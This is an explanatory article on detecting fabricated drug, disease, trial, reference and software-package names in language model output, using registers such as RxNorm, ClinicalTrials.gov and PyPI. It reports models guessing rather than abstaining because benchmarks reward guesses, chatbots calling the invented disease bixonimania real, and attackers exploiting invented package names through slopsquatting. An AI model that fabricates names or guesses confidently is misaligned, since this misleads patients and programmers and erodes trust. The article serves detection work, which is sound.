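# Detecting fabricated drugs, conditions, trial numbers, references and other named entities in language model outputs

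## What a fabricated name is and why models produce one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its output contains many named entities, which are specific things with a name or identifier, such as a drug, a disease, a clinical trial, a paper, a species or a person. Some of these names are fabricated, meaning that they refer to nothing that exists. A fabricated name usually has the right form for its field and appears in a fluent, confidently worded sentence, so a reader who does not know the field has little reason to doubt it. Researchers class such errors as "hallucination", a much broader term that covers false statements of every sort.

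Within two months in 2026, a website called News-USA Today quoted five people as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation. EFF says none of them exists. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another article quoting an EFF executive director who does not exist either. EFF suspects that AI was involved, but nobody at the site answered its messages, and it offers no direct evidence of how the articles were produced. One of the five experts was called "Sarah Chen". Many real people have that name, so searching for the name alone would not reveal that the EFF expert was invented.

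The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) describes an error in Google's 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, its family of healthcare models. The paper showed a brain scan on which Med-Gemini had diagnosed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". The brain has basal ganglia and a basilar artery, but no basilar ganglia. The paper had more than 50 authors, but an outside neurologist, Bryan Moore, was the one who noticed the error. Google called the term a misspelling that the model had picked up from its training data. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought it was much more likely a hallucination than a typo. Either way, the term matches no structure in the body, and doctors typically treat a problem in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery.

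Invented publications are probably the most familiar kind. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times apologised for an AI-generated summer reading list. EFF noted that 10 of the 15 titles and descriptions on it were false or made up. A year later Techdirt reported that South Africa had withdrawn an AI policy it had used AI to write, and that the policy's citations were fake.

### Four faults that need different checks

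A check that catches one kind of wrong name can miss another. For example, a model might summarise the hospital record of a patient with diabetes.

A model's summary may contain a drug name that doesn't belong to any drug. Such a name is a fabricated entity. You can check for one by looking the name up in an authority source, which is a register, vocabulary or database such as RxNorm for drugs, ClinicalTrials.gov for trials or Crossref for publications. A name missing from the source is unattested. This is evidence that the entity doesn't exist, but not proof, because registers take time to add new entries and omit some spellings and synonyms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly warns that a model's answer may be valid even if it doesn't match the answer key, because the key's list of aliases may be incomplete.

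The summary may also cite a real trial number for the wrong trial. A simple lookup won't catch this misattributed entity, because the number exists. Someone has to compare the register's entry with the trial the summary describes.

The summary may also list metformin, a real and very common diabetes drug, when the record never mentions it. Only comparing the summary with the record can reveal this error, because a register would show only that the drug exists. If the record does mention metformin, the summary may still wrongly call it an antibiotic. Methods that check names mostly can't catch that error, because finding it takes evidence about what metformin does.

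Published classifications group these errors differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a common one from earlier work, which separates factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the text or instructions in the prompt. The unrecorded metformin is a faithfulness error, and the other three faults are factuality errors. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues define a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates, and sort these hallucinations into five clusters, one of them for fabricated sources and guidelines. A hallucination count based on that definition gives little idea of how many names a model invented.

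### Why a model writes a plausible name

In pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, developers use a very large body of text to train the model to assign a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The model then writes by picking likely ones in turn. Neither step includes a check against a list of things that exist. Where a drug name would fit in a sentence, the model gives some probability to any string that resembles the drug names in similar sentences, even if no such drug exists.

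Names are easy to fabricate because they follow patterns. Drugs of one class often share an ending, and paper titles in a field reuse a small set of words. A model that has read thousands of examples learns the pattern well, but the pattern does not show which of the many names that fit it is real. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the three searched the web, and none gave the real title, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. One answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and another "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", both plausible titles for a dissertation in the field.

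The same paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation of why such errors arise and persist. Its first half, on pretraining, considers a classifier that must separate true statements from false ones. Half the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as this classifier if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies these statements, minus two corrections that are usually small. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because these are easy to classify. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model classifies them poorly and therefore generates errors.

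For facts of that patternless kind the argument yields a number. Take N training examples, count the questions that the examples answer exactly once, and divide by N. The result is the singleton rate, sr. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be something wholly new. A birdwatcher whose notebook is full of species sighted once should expect more new species tomorrow. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its text must likewise reserve about that much probability for facts it has never met. Since it has no means of telling which unseen candidates are true, nearly all of that probability falls on false ones. The theorem states that, with probability of at least 99%,

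err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where err is the model's error rate, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, that is, from having probabilities that match the frequencies. In the paper's example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms trim this a little. With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples they take off about two percentage points, plus δ. With one million examples they take off more than twelve, so the bound has force only for large collections. For names the number of wrong candidates is enormous and the second term all but disappears.

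Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the example of references to articles that do not exist. Miao and Kearns then tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that hallucination follows predictably from the share of facts seen once and from miscalibration. The earlier proof treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) that, in science, existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others. The assumption seems closer to the truth for names, because no rule determines which of a hundred sensible titles somebody gave to a paper.

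References raise a more awkward objection. A paper's title appears many times, on its authors' web pages, on publication servers and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons, and the bound on their error rate should be low. Yet invented references are among the most prominent hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede the mismatch in the peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They reply that the theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so a higher rate doesn't contradict it, and that the errors may arise because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The reply is consistent, but it doesn't predict how often models will invent references. If models garble even names that their training text repeats, it isn't safe to skip checking a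 name just because its field is well documented.

The second half of the argument concerns the training after pretraining, when developers teach the model to give useful and correct answers. This stage could teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say that the thing is unknown, but most tests of language models discourage abstaining. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods.

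In an experiment reported in the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, then repeated the test with a safeguard that makes the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard lowered the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%, so the model would rank lower on a leaderboard of plain accuracy. But a score that deducts a point for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%.

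*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, also says hallucinations are not inevitable. Ignorance may not be the only problem. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that ten small models had internal signals that a question was unanswerable, yet leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions.

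### How to score a check

A check on names can miss a fabricated one or flag a real one. Suppose a collection of texts contains 1,000 names, 100 of them fabricated, and a check gives these illustrative results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated names | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real names | 144 | 756 | 900 |
| Total | 224 | 776 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of fabricated names that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of real names that it wrongly flags, here 144 of 900, or 16%. Precision is the share of flagged names that are fabricated, here 80 of 224, or about 36%. Nearly two in three flagged names are real because real names outnumber fabricated ones nine to one. If the collection held only 10 fabricated names, precision would fall to about 5% at the same recall and false positive rate.

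The rates in the table are close to those of a working system. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to label the names, dates and citations in generated text. They tested the labels by planting known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The system found 729 of the 904 errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Its "hallucinated" label also covers entities for which the search found too little information, so it mixes unattested names with fabricated ones.

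Many detectors give each name a score, so their recall and false positive rate depend on the threshold the user sets. AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random fabricated name above a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for their best detector on the model Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.71 for a method that measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. A detector with a high AUC can still have poor precision, because AUC doesn't reflect how rare fabricated names are.

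### Fabrication rate and acceptance rate

Two further measures describe the model that wrote the text, and published figures often mix them. The fabrication rate is the share of names or references in model-written text that do not exist. To measure it, researchers collect the text, extract the names and references, and look each one up. The acceptance rate is the share of prompts with an invented name where the model treats the name as real. To measure it, researchers might make up a disease, ask how to treat it, and count the replies that recommend a treatment.

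The false name comes from the model in the first test and from the user in the second. The first test's rate is a fraction of names and the second's is a fraction of prompts, and neither rate predicts the other. A model might rarely invent a drug itself and still list side effects for any drug that a user makes up.

Papers may report either figure, or a different one, as a "hallucination rate". *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the term for answering when the model should have abstained. One of its tests took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions, gave the model no supporting text, and counted abstention as the only right response. A model without safeguards answered all 100 questions, so its hallucination rate was 100%. The rate would have been the same if every answer had been true, so it doesn't measure how many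 names, if any, the model invented.

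## Extracting the names and choosing a source to check them against

To check the names in a text, you need to extract them and choose a source to look them up in. A mistake in either step can make a real name look fabricated or leave a fabricated one undetected.

### Finding the names

Identifiers have fixed formats, so rules are the simplest way to extract them. A ClinicalTrials.gov number is "NCT" followed by eight digits. A DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, starts with "10." and contains a slash. A short search pattern will find nearly all identifiers of either kind, but no pattern covers the names of drugs, diseases or people.

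A common tool for extracting names from text is an entity tagger, a model trained on texts in which people have marked the names by hand. It labels each word of a sentence, for example as the start of a chemical name, the continuation of one, or not a name at all. Because it relies on spelling and the surrounding words, it can find drugs that never appeared in its training texts, but it can't determine whether a drug exists.

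The test data in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) include the sentence "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Both names are invented, but "Alostat" ends like febuxostat, a real gout drug, "candigemia" is one letter away from candidemia, a real bloodstream infection, and the words between them are typical of drug labels. A tagger would very likely label "Alostat" as a chemical and "candigemia" as a disease. The same data include PR-104, a real experimental cancer drug that a tagger might well miss because its name looks like a part number.

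A language model can also extract the names if you ask it to list every drug or reference in a text. It may leave some out, or add names that the text doesn't contain. Keeping only the names that appear word for word in the text guards against additions.

Studies of computer code show how much the results depend on the way names are extracted. Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from a public register such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes invent package names. To count these inventions, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, searched the code for install commands, but only 7% of the output contained one. They therefore also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, then asked which packages the original task would need. The answers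 to the second question may include names that appear nowhere in the code.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, took names from install commands and from import statements, the lines in which a program loads a package. An import statement doesn't always use the package's own name. For example, Python programmers install "scikit-learn" but import "sklearn". Earlier versions of the paper counted such import names as invented packages and checked names against a 2025 list that lacked newer packages. The November 2026 version corrects both errors, which lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. Of 3,445 candidate names, only 2,282 were invented. Almost 700 of the others were stray text, such as file paths and template placeholders, and 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model wrote the name.

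### Choosing an authority source

The source has to match the type of name. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) covers 5,669 invented names of skills (instruction files for AI agents). Some of these names matched a package on PyPI or npm, but that doesn't show that the skill exists.

| Type of name | Source | What it covers | How complete it is | How quickly new entries appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
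| Drugs | RxNorm | Prescription and many over-the-counter drugs sold in the United States | High for that market; weak for experimental drugs and those sold only elsewhere | Weekly and monthly updates |
| Diseases | SNOMED CT | Clinical terms of all kinds, including diseases | High for established conditions; weak for newly described ones and informal names | Monthly international releases, after editors accept a term |
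| Trials | ClinicalTrials.gov | Trials registered there, from many countries | Complete for its own numbers; lacks many old trials and those registered only elsewhere | Usually within days or weeks of submission |
| Papers | Crossref | Publications whose publishers register DOIs with it | Complete for its own DOIs; lacks papers without a DOI and DOIs from other agencies | Usually around the date of publication |
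| Genes | HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) | Approved names and symbols of human genes | Nearly complete for genes that code for proteins; lacks many informal symbols | When the committee approves a symbol |
| Species | Catalogue of Life | Described species of every group | High for birds and mammals; patchier for insects and fungi | Monthly releases, but a new species can take much longer to reach them |
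| Software packages | PyPI and npm | Public Python and JavaScript packages | Complete for what the standard install commands fetch by default | At once, with no review of a first upload |

The value of an absence depends on how many real names the register lacks. Suppose that a text contains 1,000 names, that 50 of them are fabricated, and that the register lists none of those 50. If the register covers 99% of real names, it will lack about 10 of the 950 real ones, so about 84% of the unattested names are fabricated. If it covers only 80%, it will lack 190 real names, and only about 21% of the unattested names are fabricated. In general,

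precision = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

where f is the share of names that are fabricated and c is the share of real names that the register covers.

A name's absence from a register is the strongest evidence of fabrication when the register itself issues the name. If ClinicalTrials.gov has no record of an NCT number, either the number is wrong or the record is not yet public. If PyPI has no package called X, the standard command to install X will fail. Absence is almost as strong evidence for human gene symbols, as long as the text uses the approved ones.

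Other fields are open, because anyone can coin a name without a register's approval. Doctors describe new syndromes in journals before any vocabulary lists them. A company may test a compound such as PR-104 for years without it reaching the American market, so RxNorm may not list it. There is no general register of people. In open fields, a name's absence from a register or vocabulary is weak evidence that it was fabricated, though failing to find it in a very large text collection can strengthen that evidence.

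Even in a nearly complete register, a failed lookup can be mistaken for a missing name. Churilov looked up each package name in two ways, then repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups returned "not found", and a timeout or server error made it "unknown". Deleted entries can also make a real name look fabricated. Ten of the names that the models suggested had once belonged to packages that PyPI removed because they contained malware, so a lookup today doesn't find them.

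A near match in a large register is weak evidence that a name is real. In July 2026 PyPI had about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models had invented, and 81 of them were within two single-character edits of a registered package name. Approximate matching of drug names raises a similar problem.

### Bixonimania

A name may also appear in several respectable-looking sources and still refer to nothing. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a condition called bixonimania. She wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. The condition supposedly caused sore eyes and pinkish eyelids and came from exposure to blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts, the first in March, and then posted two papers in late April and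 early May on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed.

Both papers contain obvious clues that they are fake. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, does not exist, and the name roughly means "lying loser". The May paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and assigns some of them to Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The stated funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". According to Osmanovic Thunström, the team also included the sentence "This entire paper is made up", which must have been in the April paper because the May one doesn't contain it.

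However, the May paper looked like any other medical paper, with an abstract, tables, p-values, an ethics statement and a DOI. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the word anywhere.

Chatbots soon described the invented disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from April 2024 that *Nature* collected. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers were to questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that when she described only the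 symptoms, the first suggestions were conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

She designed the experiment around training data, much of which comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But Copilot repeated the name within weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually take months to train and release a model, so Copilot may have found the posts by searching the web. The experiment doesn't show whether the name came from training data or a web search, and the published accounts don't give the share of answers that mentioned the disease.

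In November 2024 the name bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM), described it as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the fake preprints. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the disease look more real to chatbots, which is plausible, though she gives no measurements.

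*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported on the experiment a week later. On 10 April Preprints.org withdrew the May paper by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The site has also taken down the April paper. Both papers had been online for almost two years. Several chatbots began to give correct answers after the *Nature* report.

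For more than a year, a search for bixonimania could turn up blog posts, two preprints and a peer-reviewed article, all based on one team's invention. Counting mentions would have made the disease look better documented over time. A clinical vocabulary is a better test, because its editors review a term before they add it.

### Invented software packages

An invented package name becomes real as soon as somebody registers it on PyPI or npm. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, publish harmful code under one of them, and wait for programmers to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to Seth Larson, who suggested it in a conversation in April 2025.

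Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code. They collected 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, were missing from PyPI and npm. Counting each name once, 205,474 were missing. The rate of missing names averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The team treats its figures as minimums, because an invented name counted as real if somebody had already registered it. Other errors could make the figures too high, for example if a package was newer than the team's lists from January 2024.

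The team also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore predict some of the names, and a name isn't necessarily real just because a model keeps giving it.

Churilov ran the same set of prompts in April 2026 on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, close to the commercial average of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, was at 4.8% and no longer stood out. The results of the two studies are only roughly comparable because they extracted names differently. Spracklen and colleagues collected about four names per code sample, and Churilov collected fewer than one.

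Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov had accidentally published the list of names common to all five models, but the names on it were no more likely to be registered than the others. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the package names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A check for existence alone would miss these. Their detector looks each name up on PyPI, then applies a classifier trained on ten features of the name and its PyPI record, and the classifier caught the lookalikes. Churilov's 1% measures something different, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote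 it.

Raj and Sahu give the example of "pil". Python programs import a popular image library under the name PIL, but the package to install is called Pillow, so a model that tells the user to install "pil" has produced a misattributed entity.

An invented name can also spread without an attacker. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido describes "react-codeshift", apparently a blend of two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a batch of 47 model-written skills added to a public code collection in October 2025. By January 2026, people had copied the install instruction into 237 collections. Eriksen then registered the name with an empty package, which received one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to AI agents following the instructions, although download counts alone can't prove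 it.

A package's popularity is also poor evidence that it is genuine. Bar Lanyado, another security researcher, registered the invented name "huggingface-cli" as a test. According to Aikido, the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the install command into the instructions for one of its own projects.

### When one source is enough

One source is enough to reject an identifier if the source is the register that issues such identifiers and the identifier is missing from it. The lookup must have worked, though, and you need to allow for entries that are very new or that the register has deleted. One source is also enough to confirm that a name exists if editors review every entry in it, as they do for RxNorm and the HGNC's list of genes, but the model may still have attached the name to the wrong thing.

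If a name is missing from an incomplete register, it helps to check a second one with different gaps. Two registers that each cover 80% of real names would together miss only 4% if their gaps were unrelated. In the example above, that would raise precision from 21% to about 57%. The real gain is usually smaller, because a new or obscure drug is likely to be missing from both. A name found in neither is best treated as unattested until a person has looked into it.

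A name found only where anyone can add an entry, such as npm, a preprint server or the open web, also needs a second source with its own evidence that the thing exists. The *Cureus* article didn't qualify, because it relied on a fake preprint, and neither did the 237 copies of the react-codeshift instruction. A package should be older than the model's answer and have the same name in the project's official documentation. For a disease, the second source can be an entry in a clinical vocabulary or a description of patients by an unrelated group. Looking a name up twice in the same register, as Churilov did, protects against a failed lookup but not against a bad entry.

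## Looking up drug and disease names in medical vocabularies

A medical vocabulary gives each drug or disease an entry with an identifier, a preferred name and usually some synonyms. You check a name from a model's output by looking for its entry. Brand names, abbreviations and typing errors make this harder, and a search loose enough to allow for them may also match a fabricated drug name to a real drug's entry.

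### The lookup step by step

The first step is to remove quotation marks, extra spaces and notes in brackets from the name, while keeping a copy of the original. Without this cleaning, exact matching can reject a correct name. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which tested how well models list a patient's current medicines, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes added an RxNorm number in brackets after a correct drug name. Exact matching then counted the drug as two errors, a wrong answer and a missing one.

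The next step is to try an exact match. The National Library of Medicine's *findRxcuiByString*, a guide to searching the American drug vocabulary RxNorm, explains that an exact search ignores only differences in capitalisation, so it doesn't find "Lipitor 10 mg Tab". A normalised search also ignores word order, punctuation, common word endings and salt forms, so "morphine sulfate" matches morphine. It finds the Lipitor tablet and expands abbreviations, such as "hctz" for hydrochlorothiazide.

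If that fails, the next step is to try synonyms and brand names. For diseases, Mondo is a good source of synonyms because it merges several disease vocabularies into one. The Monarch Initiative's *Mondo Disease Ontology* counts 29,315 diseases, about a fifth of them animal diseases, and 69,073 exact synonyms. Mondo also lists looser synonyms, such as "autoimmune liver disease", a broad synonym of autoimmune hepatitis. A match with a loose synonym shows that people use the name, but not that it means the same disease as the entry.

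A register is a safer source than a model for the generic name behind a brand. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models on Indian prescriptions, which often give only the brand. Each model made between 446 and 600 fabrications about medicines in about 600 runs. Most were in the generic name, which the model had to infer because it wasn't on the prescription.

If nothing has matched so far, try an approximate search, which looks for entries with similar spelling. Then decide:

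- If an exact, normalised or synonym search found the name, it exists.
- If only the approximate search found something, report the original name next to the suggested one and let a person choose.
- If no search found anything, try a second source. If that fails too, record the name as unattested.

### What the search services return

Besides RxNorm, the National Library of Medicine maintains MeSH, the subject headings for medical literature, and the UMLS, which combines many vocabularies, including SNOMED CT. Orphanet maintains a vocabulary of rare diseases.

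| Vocabulary | What a match returns | What happens with near matches |
|---|---|---|
| RxNorm | Identifier, source vocabulary, rank, score and, where the licence allows, the name | Ranks and scores them |
| UMLS | Identifier, name and source vocabulary | Can match single words or parts of words, but gives no similarity score |
| MeSH | Identifier and heading, with related terms on request | Can find headings that contain or start with the text, but gives no similarity score |
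| Orphanet | Identifier (ORPHAcode), preferred name, synonyms, level of detail and definition | The UMLS includes Orphanet's names, so its search options apply there |

Only RxNorm gives a score, and it is easy to misuse because it only ranks the results of one search. In an example from the National Library of Medicine's *getApproximateMatch*, a search for "zocor 10 mg" returns three matches, each with a score of 12.76. The library's *Approximate Matching in the RxNorm API* explains that scores lost their absolute meaning in January 2022, when new search software replaced the old. The library recommends treating the results as candidates for manual review.

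Some software still applies a fixed cutoff. An add-on for the programming language R, documented in *find approx rxcui* (2025), discards matches that score below 10 by default. oanor, a company that resells access to such searches, shows on its *RxNorm API* page the misspelling "ibuprfen" correctly matched to ibuprofen with a score of 7.62. If oanor passes on the library's own scores, the add-on would discard this match.

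RxNorm's approximate search looks for spelling variants only for words with at least five letters, because short words resemble too many others. Doses and forms can't produce a match by themselves if the search also contains other words, so a search for "dimicillin 500 mg capsule", with an invented drug name, shouldn't return every 500 mg capsule in RxNorm.

A failed search can also look like a successful one. When a UMLS search finds nothing, it returns one record with the identifier "NONE" and the name "NO RESULTS", as the National Library of Medicine's *Searching the UMLS* shows. A program that only counts records would count this as a match. Similarly, the National Library of Medicine's *Versioning Policy* says that a request for a MeSH entry that doesn't exist sometimes returns the code for success. In both cases, the program has to check the content of the response.

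### Misspelt or invented?

A common measure of how alike two names are is edit distance, the smallest number of single letters you need to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer name and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer name

"Amoxicilin" is one letter short of amoxicillin, which has 11, so the similarity is 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91. In an experiment for *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the invented name "dimicillin", which is three edits from ampicillin. Both names have ten letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/10, or 0.70.

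Suppose a program accepts any match with a similarity score above 0.65. It will correct "amoxicilin" to amoxicillin, but it will also change the invented drug "dimicillin" to ampicillin. If it doesn't report the change, the results will show a real antibiotic in place of the invented drug. With a threshold of 0.95, the program flags both "dimicillin" and the harmless misspelling. With a threshold of 0.80, it flags "dimicillin" and corrects the misspelling.

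That success doesn't carry over to other names. "Amticillin" and "atenlol" in this table are made up for illustration, and "candigemia" is the invented disease from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's test data.

| Name in the text | What it is | Real name | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amoxicilin | Misspelling | amoxicillin | 1 | 0.91 |
| atenlol | Misspelling | atenolol | 1 | 0.88 |
| amticillin | Invented drug | ampicillin | 1 | 0.90 |
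| candigemia | Invented disease | candidemia | 1 | 0.90 |
| dimicillin | Invented drug | ampicillin | 3 | 0.70 |

The invented name "amticillin" is closer in spelling to ampicillin than the misspelling "atenlol" is to atenolol, so no similarity threshold can accept the misspelling and reject the invention. The spelling alone can't rule out that "amticillin" is a typing error for ampicillin.

Drug names make this problem worse because the World Health Organization standardises many of their endings. The ending "-cillin" makes up six of the ten letters of ampicillin, so any four letters followed by "-cillin" have a similarity of at least 0.60 to it. "Dimicillin" is also three edits from penicillin, so a program that picked ampicillin would be choosing arbitrarily.

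When judging a near match, knowing where the text came from helps more than the similarity threshold. People often misspell drug names but language models rarely do, so a near match is more suspicious in text that a model wrote from scratch than in a doctor's note. If the model was summarising a note, it may have copied the error, and you can check the note for the same spelling. Correcting names automatically is risky in either case because it removes the evidence that something was wrong.

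### Real names that fail the lookup

Even a well-designed lookup will flag some real names. The main causes are:

- Drugs under trial. A trial register or a chemical database is more likely than RxNorm to list a company code such as PR-104.
- Foreign brands. Monomil XL is a British brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, so an American vocabulary may lack it. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that an AI system mistook it for three different things in three cases: a product containing clopidogrel, a calcium channel blocker and an opioid. The study suggests looking up what a product contains in the British sources BNF or dm+d. This would also confirm that the brand exists.
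- Newly named substances. Eli Lilly's experimental obesity drug LY3437943 later received the name retatrutide. A copy of a vocabulary made before the naming can't contain the new name. Diseases get new names too: Vasilevsky, Mungall and colleagues (2025) list 24 new terms in *monarch-initiative/mondo*, the notes to Mondo's August 2025 release, including "GRIN disorder".
- Outdated disease names. The same release changed the label "Asperger syndrome" to "obsolete Asperger syndrome", and "progeria" to "obsolete progeria". An exact search of the labels for either old name would now fail. MeSH adds a similar prefix, and the UMLS leaves out matches on obsolete terms unless you ask for them.
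- Abbreviations. RxNorm recognises "hctz" but not "HYDROCHLOROT", a cut-off form of the same drug's name. Others are ambiguous: "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, so you need the rest of the sentence to know what to look up.

Orphanet has a further gap because it lists only rare diseases. In *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases*, Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026) count 6,527 disorders as of July 2025. To add a new one, Orphanet requires published descriptions of at least two unrelated patients, or of two relatives if the genetic cause is clear. A real syndrome seen in only one patient won't be listed. But Orphanet never deletes a code or reassigns it to another disease, so you can still identify an outdated entry.

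### Why compound disease names are harder

Most generic drug names are single words with no other use, but many disease names combine ordinary medical words for a body part, a cause or a time course. Each word can be real even if the combination isn't, as with the "basilar ganglia" in Google's Med-Gemini paper.

Searching for the separate words in a name won't reveal that the name is invented. According to the documentation of a UMLS search tool hosted on JuliaHub, a word search for "Heart Disease, Acute" returns every concept containing any of the three words. Under that rule, almost any invented combination of medical words would get results. The current UMLS service has a separate setting for partial matches, which is off by default, so its word search may be stricter. Either way, checking a name requires comparing the whole phrase with the names returned.

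Edit distance doesn't help either, because one wrong character hardly changes a long name. Mondo lists "mitochondrial complex I deficiency, nuclear type 37", which is 51 characters long. An invented "nuclear type 97" differs by one character, so its similarity is 0.98, higher than the similarity between the misspelling "amoxicilin" and "amoxicillin".

But requiring an exact match for the whole phrase would flag many real conditions. Doctors can add a side, severity or duration to a disease without creating a new one, and no vocabulary lists every combination. A reasonable compromise is to remove such words and require an exact match for the rest. For example, "old left basilar ganglia infarct" would become "basilar ganglia infarct". "Infarct" is a real term, but the full remaining phrase should have no exact match, so a person would review it. Gene names, numbers and body parts have to stay,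 because changing one of them usually changes the disease.

Searching only the right kind of entry also helps. In May 2026 the National Library of Medicine added a filter to the UMLS search that can restrict results to one type, such as diseases, so that a disease name can't match a body part or procedure that shares a word with it.

### What published systems have measured

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a system's precision and recall in detecting fabricated drug or disease names. Such a test would need a set of names labeled as real or invented, including real names that cause false alarms, such as foreign brands and outdated terms. The closest studies measure how many names or codes match entries in a vocabulary.

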